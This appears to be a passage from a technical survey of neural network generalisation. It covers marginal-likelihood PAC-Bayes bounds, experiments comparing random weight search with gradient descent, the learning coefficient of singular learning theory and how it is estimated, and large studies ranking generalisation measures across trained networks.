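
P(S) includes every setting of the weights that fits the data. The bound therefore avoids the looseness that ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds have when their posterior concentrates on one of many equivalent settings.

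P(S) is also directly related to how fast the network learns. It is the chance of getting the first label right, times the chance of getting the second right given the first, and so on. The negative logarithm of each factor is roughly the error rate at that stage, so the bound is roughly the average error rate during learning. If the error falls as n^(−α), this average is 1/(1 − α) times the final error, or twice the final error for α = 0.5. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove this for large n, provided the predicted error does not vary too much between examples.

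A probability like e^(−1000) is too small to estimate by drawing random networks, but P(S) can be approximated in two steps. The first step treats the network's layers as infinitely wide. In that limit, a random network's outputs on the n training inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a Gaussian process), and the covariance between two outputs depends on the architecture and on how similar the two inputs are. P(S) is then the probability that a draw from this distribution has the right sign on every training example. This probability has no simple formula, so the second step estimates it with a standard approximation called expectation propagation. The computation grows as n³, which limits it to about 100,000 examples.

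The experiments covered 19 architectures and five image datasets, each reduced to two classes. With 10,000 images and true labels, the bound was below 50%, and it rose with the measured error as the share of corrupted labels grew. As the amount of data increased, the bound and the error fell at about the same rate. On 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, both were lowest with average pooling, higher with max pooling and highest with no pooling.

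The bound is rigorous only for exact random sampling from the weights that fit the data, so applying it to ordinary networks assumes that gradient descent finds much the same functions as random sampling. Neither approximation comes with a limit on its error, and the infinite-width calculation leaves out any effect of width or of the training algorithm.

### Random search against gradient descent

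In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues reported evidence that stochastic gradient descent finds functions with probabilities close to those from randomly sampling weights that fit the training data, but they relied on the infinite-width approximation. Chiang and colleagues avoided this approximation by running guess and check, which draws random weights until they fit the data, on real networks with very small training sets. They reported test accuracy comparable to that of gradient descent.

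In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the similar performance of gradient descent and random search to poor initial weights. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to classify 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for random search. With a standard initialisation, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Large initial weights produce large outputs, so once a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny and training practically stops. Random search is unaffected because rescaling a layer does not change the predicted labels.

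Starting gradient descent from networks that random search had found also improved test accuracy in almost every case. Both results suggest that gradient descent finds networks that generalise better than most networks that fit the same few examples.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better with gradient descent, but with random search, width hardly changed their accuracy or their chance of fitting the data. This agrees with the theorem of Buzaglo et al., in which width has a small effect. Chiang et al. had reported that width helps random search too, after comparing networks with similar losses normalised by their weight norms. Peleg and Hein showed that a different normalisation reverses this result. Adding layers made random search worse, and made gradient descent worse or left it unchanged.

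These experiments used at most 32 training images. A random labelling has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of matching 32 two-class labels, so guess and check soon becomes impractical as the training set grows.

Pakman and colleagues estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, for as many as 600 images in ten classes. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists use to count the states of a system. It takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few binary weights at a time. Each time it visits a combination of accuracies, it raises its estimate for that combination and becomes less likely to accept moves back there. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. The longest run took 645 hours.

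The table gives the results for their smallest network, which has 75,958 binary weights. The accuracy listed for random search is the one at which the number of weight settings that fit the data is highest.

| Dataset and number of training images | Random search, test accuracy | Gradient descent, test accuracy | Error of random search relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 times |
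| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 times |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 times |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 times |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 times |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage over random search generally shrinks with more data, based on the shrinking gap in accuracy. This would reconcile the results of Peleg and Hein with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and found that typical low-loss networks did as well as or better than those from gradient descent in many of their models. But the accuracy gap on MNIST shrinks partly because both methods are approaching 100%. The ratio of random search's error rate to gradient descent's was higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three architectures on MNIST, and lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST,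 so the evidence that random search catches up is mixed.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simple model in which a product of matrices has to reproduce partly observed data. The volume hypothesis provably fails there when the network is wide relative to its depth, and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

### Measuring the volume around a network

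For larger networks, researchers can only estimate the volume around a network that training has already found. Such estimates test a weaker form of the hypothesis, that training ends in a basin with probability proportional to the basin's volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, find this form more realistic than the claim that training samples exactly from all the weights that fit the data.

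Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. For N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. A few directions with very large r dominate this average, and random sampling almost always misses them, so the plain estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They also measure volume under the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights, because some regions are infinitely large under a uniform measure. For example, a weight attached to a pixel that is always blank can take any value without affecting the predictions.

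One estimate for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, is that random initial weights would match the trained model's predictions to within 0.01 nats with a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000. As a code length, this is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits normally used to store each weight. The estimate is therefore far too loose to give a useful generalisation bound. It also covers only weights near the trained model's, and leaves out equivalent weights elsewhere.

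Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, one of them with an extra loss term that made it fail on new images. The network trained to fail ended with the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, its volume was larger, because the extra term slowed its learning. Volume generally shrinks as a network learns, so a large volume can mean that a network has learned little. Scherlis and Belrose measured volume at a fixed tolerance, whereas the learning coefficient describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero.

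### Networks trained on more data

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A fully connected network trained on 60 MNIST images reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both networks fit the 60 images, so both are minima of the loss on those images. In that loss landscape, the network trained on 60 images had the larger basin, even though it generalised worse.

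This contradicts the idea that the flattest fit is the best one, but it agrees with the claim that training tends to find large basins. According to Fan and colleagues, good minima already exist when the training set is small, but their basins are too small to find. More examples raise the loss in the large basins of poor networks, until the basins of better networks are the largest that remain. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set also led to smaller basins, but those networks generalised badly, so deliberately searching for small basins would not help.

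The result is also consistent with the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, which guarantees little for so few examples. With δ = 0.1 and 60 examples, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 50% only if p is at least about one in a billion.

The pattern held on four image datasets. In arithmetic modulo 97 and a simple spiral classification task, however, training on less data sometimes found smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that these small basins may be numerous enough to have a large total volume. They did not count the basins, though, and the same explanation could reconcile the hypothesis with almost any measurement of a single basin.

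Results on the arithmetic task also show that a simple function that generalises well can have a small basin. Fan and colleagues trained a network on a third of the possible sums for ten times longer than usual. Its training loss barely changed, but its test accuracy rose sharply while its basin kept shrinking. Earlier studies found that networks in this situation replace memorised answers with a simple rule based on the cyclic structure of the sums.

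## The learning coefficient of singular learning theory

The learning coefficient describes how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss goes to zero. It is the central quantity of singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since 2001. It replaces the number of weights as the measure of a model's complexity, and can be far smaller than that number. A theorem from 2026 gives a generalisation bound that depends on the learning coefficient, but no work on it so far has given a non-vacuous bound of this kind for a real network.

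### Many weights for one function

Classical statistics assumes that the loss near its minimum curves upwards in all d directions, like a bowl. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum then fill an ellipsoid of volume cε^(d/2), where only the constant c depends on the curvatures. This assumption holds for regular models, in which different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is always invertible.

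Neural networks have redundant weights, so statisticians call them singular rather than regular models. For example, if the two-weight network w₁w₂x is learning the function x, all weights on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 are equivalent, and the Hessian of the loss has an eigenvalue of 0 along that curve. If the true function is 0 instead, the excess loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², and the minima form a cross along the two axes. At the centre of the cross the whole Hessian is zero, so a quadratic approximation cannot describe how the loss rises. Larger networks have many more flat directions, including the incoming weights of unused hidden units.

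### Volume and its exponent

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient through the volume V(ε) of the weights whose excess loss is below ε. The loss here is the population loss, not the training loss. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Watanabe's original, global coefficient uses the volume in the entire weight space, while the local coefficient of a minimum uses only the volume in a small ball around it. λ is d/2 for a regular model and can be much smaller for a singular one. When m is 1, halving a small ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the weights takes λ more bits.

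Two losses with two weights each show the difference. The points where w₁² + w₂² is below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1 and m is 1. For w₁²w₂², restrict both weights to values between −1 and 1. The condition is then that |w₁w₂| is below √ε, and integrating over the square gives an area of

4√ε + 2√ε ln(1/ε)

The term with the logarithm dominates for small ε, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

| Permitted excess loss ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
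|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Lowering ε by a factor of 100 divides the disc's area by 100, but the area around the cross only by 6 or 7.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, review the general method for finding λ. The method changes coordinates until the loss is a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) …, times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates stretches volumes by another product of powers, u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) …. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/2kⱼ, and m is the number of coordinates that give this value. The loss w₁²w₂² already has the required form, and both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = a, w₂ = ab turns the loss into a²(1 + b²) and stretches areas by |a|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.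 A theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for any analytic loss (one that equals a convergent power series near every point), though they can be very hard to find.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, so the rescaling objection to flatness does not apply to λ. In the two-weight network with w₁w₂ = 1, the local coefficient is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the Hessian trace is 2 at the first point and 100 at the second.

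A drawback of this invariance is that λ does not depend on how steep a direction is, provided it is not exactly flat. The loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂² has the same coefficient as w₁² + w₂². But if both weights lie between −1 and 1, the first loss barely constrains w₂ until ε falls below about 0.000001, so above that value the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/2.

### Evidence and Bayesian prediction error

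Watanabe's results concern Bayesian learning, which averages over all weights according to how well they fit the data. As n grows, the marginal likelihood Z(n) of the n training examples, also called the Bayesian evidence, satisfies

−ln Z(n) = n × (training loss at the best weights) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + (a bounded random term)

The loss is the negative log-probability of the data, in nats. For regular models, the second term is (d/2) ln n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models.

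Watanabe also proved that the averaged predictions of the Bayesian posterior have an expected excess loss of about λ/n. With λ = 500 and 50,000 examples, that is 0.01 nats per example. A regular model with a million weights would have a λ of 500,000, so the formula would give 10 nats, though it no longer applies with so few examples per weight.

Singular models can have minima with different local coefficients, and the minimum around which the posterior concentrates can change with n. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The second fits the data better by 0.01n nats, but its complexity penalty is 40 ln n nats larger. The posterior therefore concentrates around the simpler minimum until n reaches about 43,000, and then around the more accurate one. Researchers call this switch a phase transition.

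The theorems assume that the examples are independent, the weight space is closed and bounded, and the loss is analytic in the weights. The last assumption rules out applying them directly to ReLU networks. The true distribution need not belong to the model, but the difference in loss between any weights and the best ones must have a variance at most proportional to its mean. The results also hold only in the limit as n goes to infinity with the model fixed.

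### A finite-sample bound

Wang and Yang connect the learning coefficient to PAC-Bayes theory through the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−ωnR̂(w)), where φ is a prior density and ω is a chosen constant.

They replace Watanabe's variance condition with a stronger one of a kind named after Sergei Bernstein. Let ℓ(w) be the loss of weights w on a random example minus that of the best weights, and let R(w) be its expected value, the excess risk. For some constants L and b, every w must satisfy

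E[ exp( s(ℓ(w) − R(w)) ) ] ≤ exp( s²L R(w)/2 ) whenever |s| ≤ 1/(2b)

Weights that are nearly as good as the best must therefore have nearly the same loss as the best weights on almost every example. Comparing the two then involves little noise, which makes a rate close to 1/n possible instead of 1/√n. The condition holds for squared loss with L = 32B² + 4σ² if the predictions never exceed B in size and the label noise has Gaussian-like tails with scale σ. It also holds for logistic loss near the best predictor if the scores are bounded and no label is almost certain.

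For small enough ω, the average excess risk under the Gibbs posterior is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) × [ −ln ∫ exp( −(1 + ωL/2)ωn R(w)/2 ) φ(w) dw + ln(2/δ) ]

The proof applies the change of measure from the PAC-Bayes theorem twice, once to bound the population risk by the training risk and once for the reverse. The training data then drop out of the integral, which depends only on the prior and the population risk. The volume law applies directly to such an integral, and Wang and Yang replace the square bracket with

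λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀

where C₀ does not depend on n. Apart from the logarithm, this has the same dependence on λ and n as Watanabe's λ/n, but it comes with a stated probability instead of a limit.

### Matrices and ReLU networks

Wang and Yang calculate λ for matrix completion, in which a learner has to recover a matrix from noisy observations of some of its entries. The true matrix has d₁ rows, d₂ columns and rank r. The learner represents it as a product of a d₁ × H matrix and an H × d₂ matrix, with H larger than r. Then λ is half the smallest value of

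h(t) = r(d₁ + d₂ − r) + t(d₁ − r) + (H − r − t)(d₂ − r − t)

over whole numbers t from 0 to H − r, and m is the number of values of t that reach this minimum. (The theorem as printed has a sign error in one of its four cases, so the formula here follows the proof.) The network w₁w₂x with a true function of 0 is the smallest example. It has d₁ = d₂ = H = 1 and r = 0, so h is 1 at both t = 0 and t = 1, which again gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

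For ReLU networks, Wang and Yang use a 2023 result by Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe. Under this result, if a smaller network computes the true function, λ is at most half the number of weights in that smaller network, however large the trained network is. The table compares λ with half the number of weights, which is what λ equals in a regular model.

| Model | Half the number of weights | λ |
|---|---|---|
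| Matrix of 1,000 × 20, true rank 2, H = 10 | 5,100 | 1,090 |
| Matrix of 100 × 100, true rank 2, H = 10 | 1,000 | 582 |
| ReLU network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000, true function from two hidden layers of 20 | 551,501 | at most 1,231 |

The ReLU result assumes that a small network produces the true labels, as does the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues about random search.

### What the bound gives in numbers

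Wang and Yang do not evaluate their bound numerically, but we can estimate its size. Suppose the predictions and the true function lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has σ = 1. Then L is 36, and the best choice of ω makes the factor in front of the bracket 144/n. The excess squared error cannot exceed 4, so the bound is informative only when it is below 4. With 50,000 examples, and counting only the λ ln n term in the bracket, this requires λ to be below about 128. Using the upper limit on λ for the ReLU network in the table, the bound would need roughly 590,000 examples to fall below 4.

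The constants can matter much more than λ. Wang and Yang give an explicit constant for matrix completion. For the 1,000 × 20 matrix, its main term is about 10 million, while λ ln n is only about 10,800 with 20,000 observations. If the entries and the noise have the same scale as in the previous example, this constant keeps the bound vacuous until there are about 370 million observations, although the matrix has only 20,000 entries. The constant comes from a rough calculation, and a more careful proof might reduce it greatly.

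For a real image or language network, one can measure the training loss and draw approximate samples from a Gibbs posterior, but the integral cannot be computed because it contains the unknown population risk. Exact values of λ exist for matrix factorisation, deep linear networks (networks without activation functions) and a few other models. Calculating the ReLU limit requires the size of the smallest network that computes the true function, which nobody knows for photographs or text. Even if λ were known, C₀ would still be unknown. The marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis gave informative numbers, but it estimates the evidence directly for a given training set, without using λ.

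### Zero error from random interpolation

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, use related geometry to prove a much stronger result about weights drawn at random from all those that fit the training data exactly. Let d be the number of weights and d₀ the dimension of the set of weights that compute the true function. With at least d − d₀ + 1 training examples, the test error is exactly zero with probability 1.

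The proof works by counting dimensions, since fitting one example exactly imposes one equation on the weights. Each new random example therefore removes at least one dimension from the set of weights that fit the data but compute a wrong function. The weights that compute the true function satisfy every equation, so no example shrinks the set they form. Once the wrong set has a lower dimension than the true set, a random draw from the weights that fit the data almost never lands in the wrong set, just as a random point in a square almost never lands on a given line.

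λ equals (d − d₀)/2 where the set of true weights is smooth and the loss rises quadratically away from it.

For deep linear networks, the threshold is at most one more than the number of weights in the teacher, regardless of the size of the trained network. For other fully connected networks, the upper bound on the threshold grows with width. With the layer sizes in the table above and an analytic activation function instead of ReLU, the upper bound is 23,042 examples, compared with 1.1 million weights.

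The theorem requires noiseless labels, analytic activations and a model that can represent the true function. It also relies on labels that are exact real numbers, each of which can carry unlimited information. A class label such as "cat" only requires one score to exceed the others, and this inequality usually removes no dimensions. A version of the theorem for imperfect fits covers weights within a distance ε of an exact fit and gives an error of order ε² with probability 1 − O(ε).

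Yoshida and colleagues tested the threshold on small deep linear networks by random search and found low test loss beyond it, as predicted. They also tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, but there they had to estimate d₀. To do so, they trained 30,000 networks on the full dataset and estimated the dimension of the set on which the resulting weights lie. Since 30,000 points span at most 29,999 dimensions, this method cannot detect a higher dimension. They also trained the networks with the Adam optimiser instead of sampling them randomly, though a search method without gradients gave similar results. The LeNet experiment is therefore only a weak check of the theorem.

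### A code based on volume

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows that λ also governs the length of a code. A sender and a receiver share a model, and the sender transmits n examples in a two-part message.

1. Both sides hold the same finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model is within a KL divergence of ε of one on the list. The sender names one that is close to the best fit. Its codeword has a length of −ln(share of weight space whose distributions are within ε of it), so distributions with a large volume get short names.
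2. The sender then encodes the data using that distribution.

The excess length is the length of the whole message minus what it would have been if both sides had known the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, with ε proportional to 1/n, the excess is

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + (a bounded random term)

A tolerance of 1/n adds about 1 nat to the encoded data. Halving the tolerance would save at most about half a nat of that, but would lengthen the name by λ ln 2 nats. The proof assumes that examples are independent, that the model can represent the true distribution, and that probabilities never fall below some positive minimum. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, though they suggest treating each full-length chunk of training text as one example.

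If one could compute the volumes, one could use the codeword's length directly in a compression bound. Nobody can compute them for a real network, so Urdshals and colleagues instead tested whether λ is related to ordinary compression. Rounding d weights while raising the loss by at most ε should, by an informal argument, take about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

Researchers rounded the weights of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at many stages of training. For each model and stage, they found the smallest number of rounding intervals that raised the loss by at most 0.5 nats, which typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 39%. They compared this number with a sampling-based estimate of the local learning coefficient. For every model, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 after they excluded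 some stages.

This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because both quantities rise during training and would correlate even without a direct connection. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of intervals, not for the number itself. Its absolute values are far too low. With estimated coefficients in the hundreds and 6.9 billion weights, it gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas practical rounding uses several bits. One reason is that the argument compares only volumes, and a small cube of rounded weights can stick out of a long, thin region of low loss even when the cube has less volume.

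Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. Models with higher estimated coefficients generally tolerated less reduction in the rank of their weight matrices, but for the largest model the relationship levelled off late in training. When Urdshals and colleagues removed attention heads, the loss curves were too uneven to compare with the coefficient.

### Estimating the local coefficient

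The volume law can be used to estimate λ by sampling. Weights near a minimum are drawn with probability proportional to exp(−t × excess loss). If m is 1, the excess loss ε of a draw has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−tε), whose mean is λ/t. Multiplying the average excess loss by t therefore gives λ.

Lau and colleagues turned this into a practical estimator. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starting at the trained weights w* and taking small steps that each combine a gradient computed on a batch of examples, a pull of strength γ back towards w*, and random noise. It then discards the early steps, averages the training loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at w* and multiplies the result by t. In theory, t should be n/ln n.

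For deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, the estimates of the learning coefficient λ were close to its known values. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. The true coefficients of these networks are unknown, so Lau and colleagues interpret only the differences in estimates between similar networks.

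The pull towards w* affects what the estimator measures. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give its value for a quadratic loss with curvatures μᵢ:

½ Σ (t/γ)μᵢ / (1 + (t/γ)μᵢ)

A direction with curvature well above γ/t adds about 1/2 to the estimate, as it should. One with curvature well below γ/t adds only about (t/2γ)μᵢ. For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues used t = 30 and γ = 300 because the prescribed temperature did not give stable estimates. With these settings, a curvature of 1,000 adds 0.495, a curvature of 10 adds 0.25 and a curvature of 0.1 adds 0.005. If most curvatures are well below 10, the estimate is close to 0.05 times the Hessian trace. It would then be an ordinary measure of sharpness, with the same sensitivity to rescaling, rather than a count of constrained directions.

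The estimator can also fail when training has not reached a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that on a loss with a constant slope g and no curvature, the estimate is −(t²/γ)‖g‖². With the Pythia settings, a slope of length 1 contributes −3, although a learning coefficient can never be negative. An alternative estimator, t² times the variance of the loss, does not require the loss at w*. But measuring the loss on small batches adds noise to this variance. In Cai's experiments on small MNIST networks, this noise made up 77.5% of the measured variance at one stage of training.

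Nobody has verified the estimates for large networks against true values. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the sampler is probably biased even in very long runs, by an amount that depends on the step size, and typical networks do not meet the assumptions of the theorems that guarantee convergence. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, with the standard pull towards the trained weights, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained model. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions outweighed the loss, so the samples reflected only the pull.

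### From Bayesian theory to trained networks

Even perfect estimates of λ would not give a guarantee for an ordinary network, partly because the theory describes the limit of unlimited data for a model of fixed size. With n examples, the relevant tolerance is around 1/n. For the loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂², 50,000 examples give a tolerance of 0.00002, at which the second weight can still vary almost freely. The volume then behaves as if λ were 1/2, although its true value is 1. A network with many nearly flat directions could need far more data than exist before λ describes its behaviour. Wang and Yang's integral avoids this problem because it is valid for every n, even with more weights than examples. The problem returns when they replace the integral with λ ln n and an unknown constant.

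Training also produces a single network instead of a Bayesian average, and this difference can matter a lot when labels are random. The best prediction for random labels gives every class equal probability. This is a very simple function, so λ should be small and the Bayesian average should come close to it. Cheng and Spiegel's averaged predictions reached the best possible loss, but their individual networks did much worse. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation of phase transitions is mature only for Bayesian learning, and that the evidence for stochastic gradient descent is purely experimental.

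The coefficient is also defined using the population loss, but the estimator uses the training loss. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in deep linear networks. In an overparameterised network, however, the two losses can have very different shapes. With one output and squared loss, the Hessian of the training loss at a perfect fit has rank at most n. If the fitting weights form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, the training loss has a coefficient of at most n/2, whether the labels are true or random. The population loss has no such limit. Measuring the loss on held-out data would come closer to the definition, but the trained weights are usually not at a minimum of that loss, so the estimate could be negative.

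## Tests of the measures on many trained networks

A generalisation measure is a number that should be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. Most are terms taken from bounds, such as a weight norm or a sharpness term, without the constants needed for a guarantee. In large tests on small image networks, some sharpness measures ranked networks fairly well on average, and several norm measures ranked them backwards. A stricter test of 24 measures found that each failed completely for at least one change to the training setup.

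### How a ranking can mislead

To test a measure, researchers train networks with different settings, compute the measure and the generalisation gap for each network, and compare how the two rank the networks. The usual score is again Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which is the share of network pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly.

A high τ can be misleading. Suppose we train nine networks, one for each combination of three depths and three learning rates, and get these generalisation gaps and values of the measure.

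| Depth | Low learning rate | Medium learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | gap 22%, measure 7 | gap 21%, measure 8 | gap 20%, measure 9 |
| 4 layers | gap 17%, measure 4 | gap 16%, measure 5 | gap 15%, measure 6 |
| 8 layers | gap 12%, measure 1 | gap 11%, measure 2 | gap 10%, measure 3 |

The measure ranks all 27 pairs with different depths correctly and all nine pairs with the same depth incorrectly, so τ is (27 − 9)/36, or 0.5. But we could learn as much by counting layers, and the measure always gets the effect of the learning rate backwards.

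Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore introduced a second score, Ψ, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They compute τ only among networks that differ in a single setting, average it over all values of the other settings, and then average the results across settings. In the example, this gives 1 for depth and −1 for the learning rate, so Ψ is 0. In their experiments, a measure that depended only on depth and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of 0.11.

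### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three options each: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Including repeats and networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and used them to test over 40 measures.

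Each network was trained until its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in their generalisation gaps.

The table gives rank correlations for the CIFAR-10 networks. For comparison, the last row ranks the networks by their true gap plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

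| Measure | Only dropout varies | Only depth varies | Ψ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 0 | −0.91 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Spectral bound | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.83 | 0.53 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Norm of all the weights | −0.52 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Inverse of the margin | −0.59 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
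| PAC-Bayes bound | −0.08 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | −0.36 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Variation of the gradient between batches, end of training | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| True gap with noise | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

(The paper prints the margin's correlations with opposite signs in two places. The signs here agree with its text, which reports that larger margins went with smaller gaps.)

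The spectral bound ranked networks backwards for all seven settings. Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps, but the product of their spectral norms was larger. Dropout also shrank the gap while increasing the norms. These results show that spectral complexity was not what made some of these networks generalise better than others. They are consistent with the theorem, because an upper limit on the error can rise while the error itself falls.

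The best measure was relative worst-case sharpness. It is the inverse of the largest perturbation, scaled to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at or below 10%. But the full bound built on this perturbation had a Ψ of only −0.06. When only depth or only width varied, the bound had the same correlations as the number of weights, which suggests that the number of weights dominates the formula. The success of the sharpness measure, which is only one part of the bound, therefore gives little support to the full bound.

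Jiang and colleagues tested only small convolutional networks on two datasets, and the success of relative sharpness did not carry over to the vision transformers that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested.

A correlation also does not show that a measure affects the gap. A higher learning rate might reduce sharpness and thereby the gap, or it might reduce the two separately. To distinguish these cases, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information the order of two networks' measures gives about the order of their gaps once up to two of the settings are known, and took the lowest value over all choices of those settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, relative sharpness scored 0.054, slightly more than the 0.050 scored by the true gap with noise of 5 percentage points added.

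However, a version of the spectral bound scored 0.056 despite a τ of −0.58. The calculation ignores direction, so a measure that always ranks networks in the wrong order scores the same as one that always ranks them correctly. The method also assumes that the settings affect the gap only through some measure. Jiang and colleagues call their approach a small step towards finding causes.

### Judging by the worst case

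If a measure is always right about nine changes to the training setup and always wrong about a tenth, its average error is only 10%, which hides the complete failure on the tenth. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, so they judged 24 measures by their worst results.

Each of their comparisons used two setups that differed in one respect, such as having two layers or three. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setup, which gave 100 pairs per comparison. They then calculated how often the measure and the gap changed in opposite directions, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in the gap. They left out comparisons in which the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

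Each of the 24 measures got every pair wrong in at least one comparison. Judged by its worst comparison, each measure did worse than a coin flip, which would be wrong about half the time in each.

The failures depended on the setting:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. But some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose, mostly in small networks with two layers of width 8. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same problem in larger networks.
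- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. A PAC-Bayes flatness measure did well for the change from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter, because width barely changed the gap. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out noise, so their correlations for width are less reliable.
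- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others. In the earlier study, the spectral bound and the distance from the initial weights had correlations of about −0.7 when only the learning rate varied.

Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, but none in the later study did, so a measure's score depends as much on the choice of networks as on the measure. Still, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures did well on average in both studies, and the spectral measures did badly in both.

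The worst case is a harsh standard, because one bad comparison among thousands is enough for a measure to fail. Dziugaite and colleagues use the failures to find the conditions in which a measure works, and do not expect a theory to hold under every possible change.

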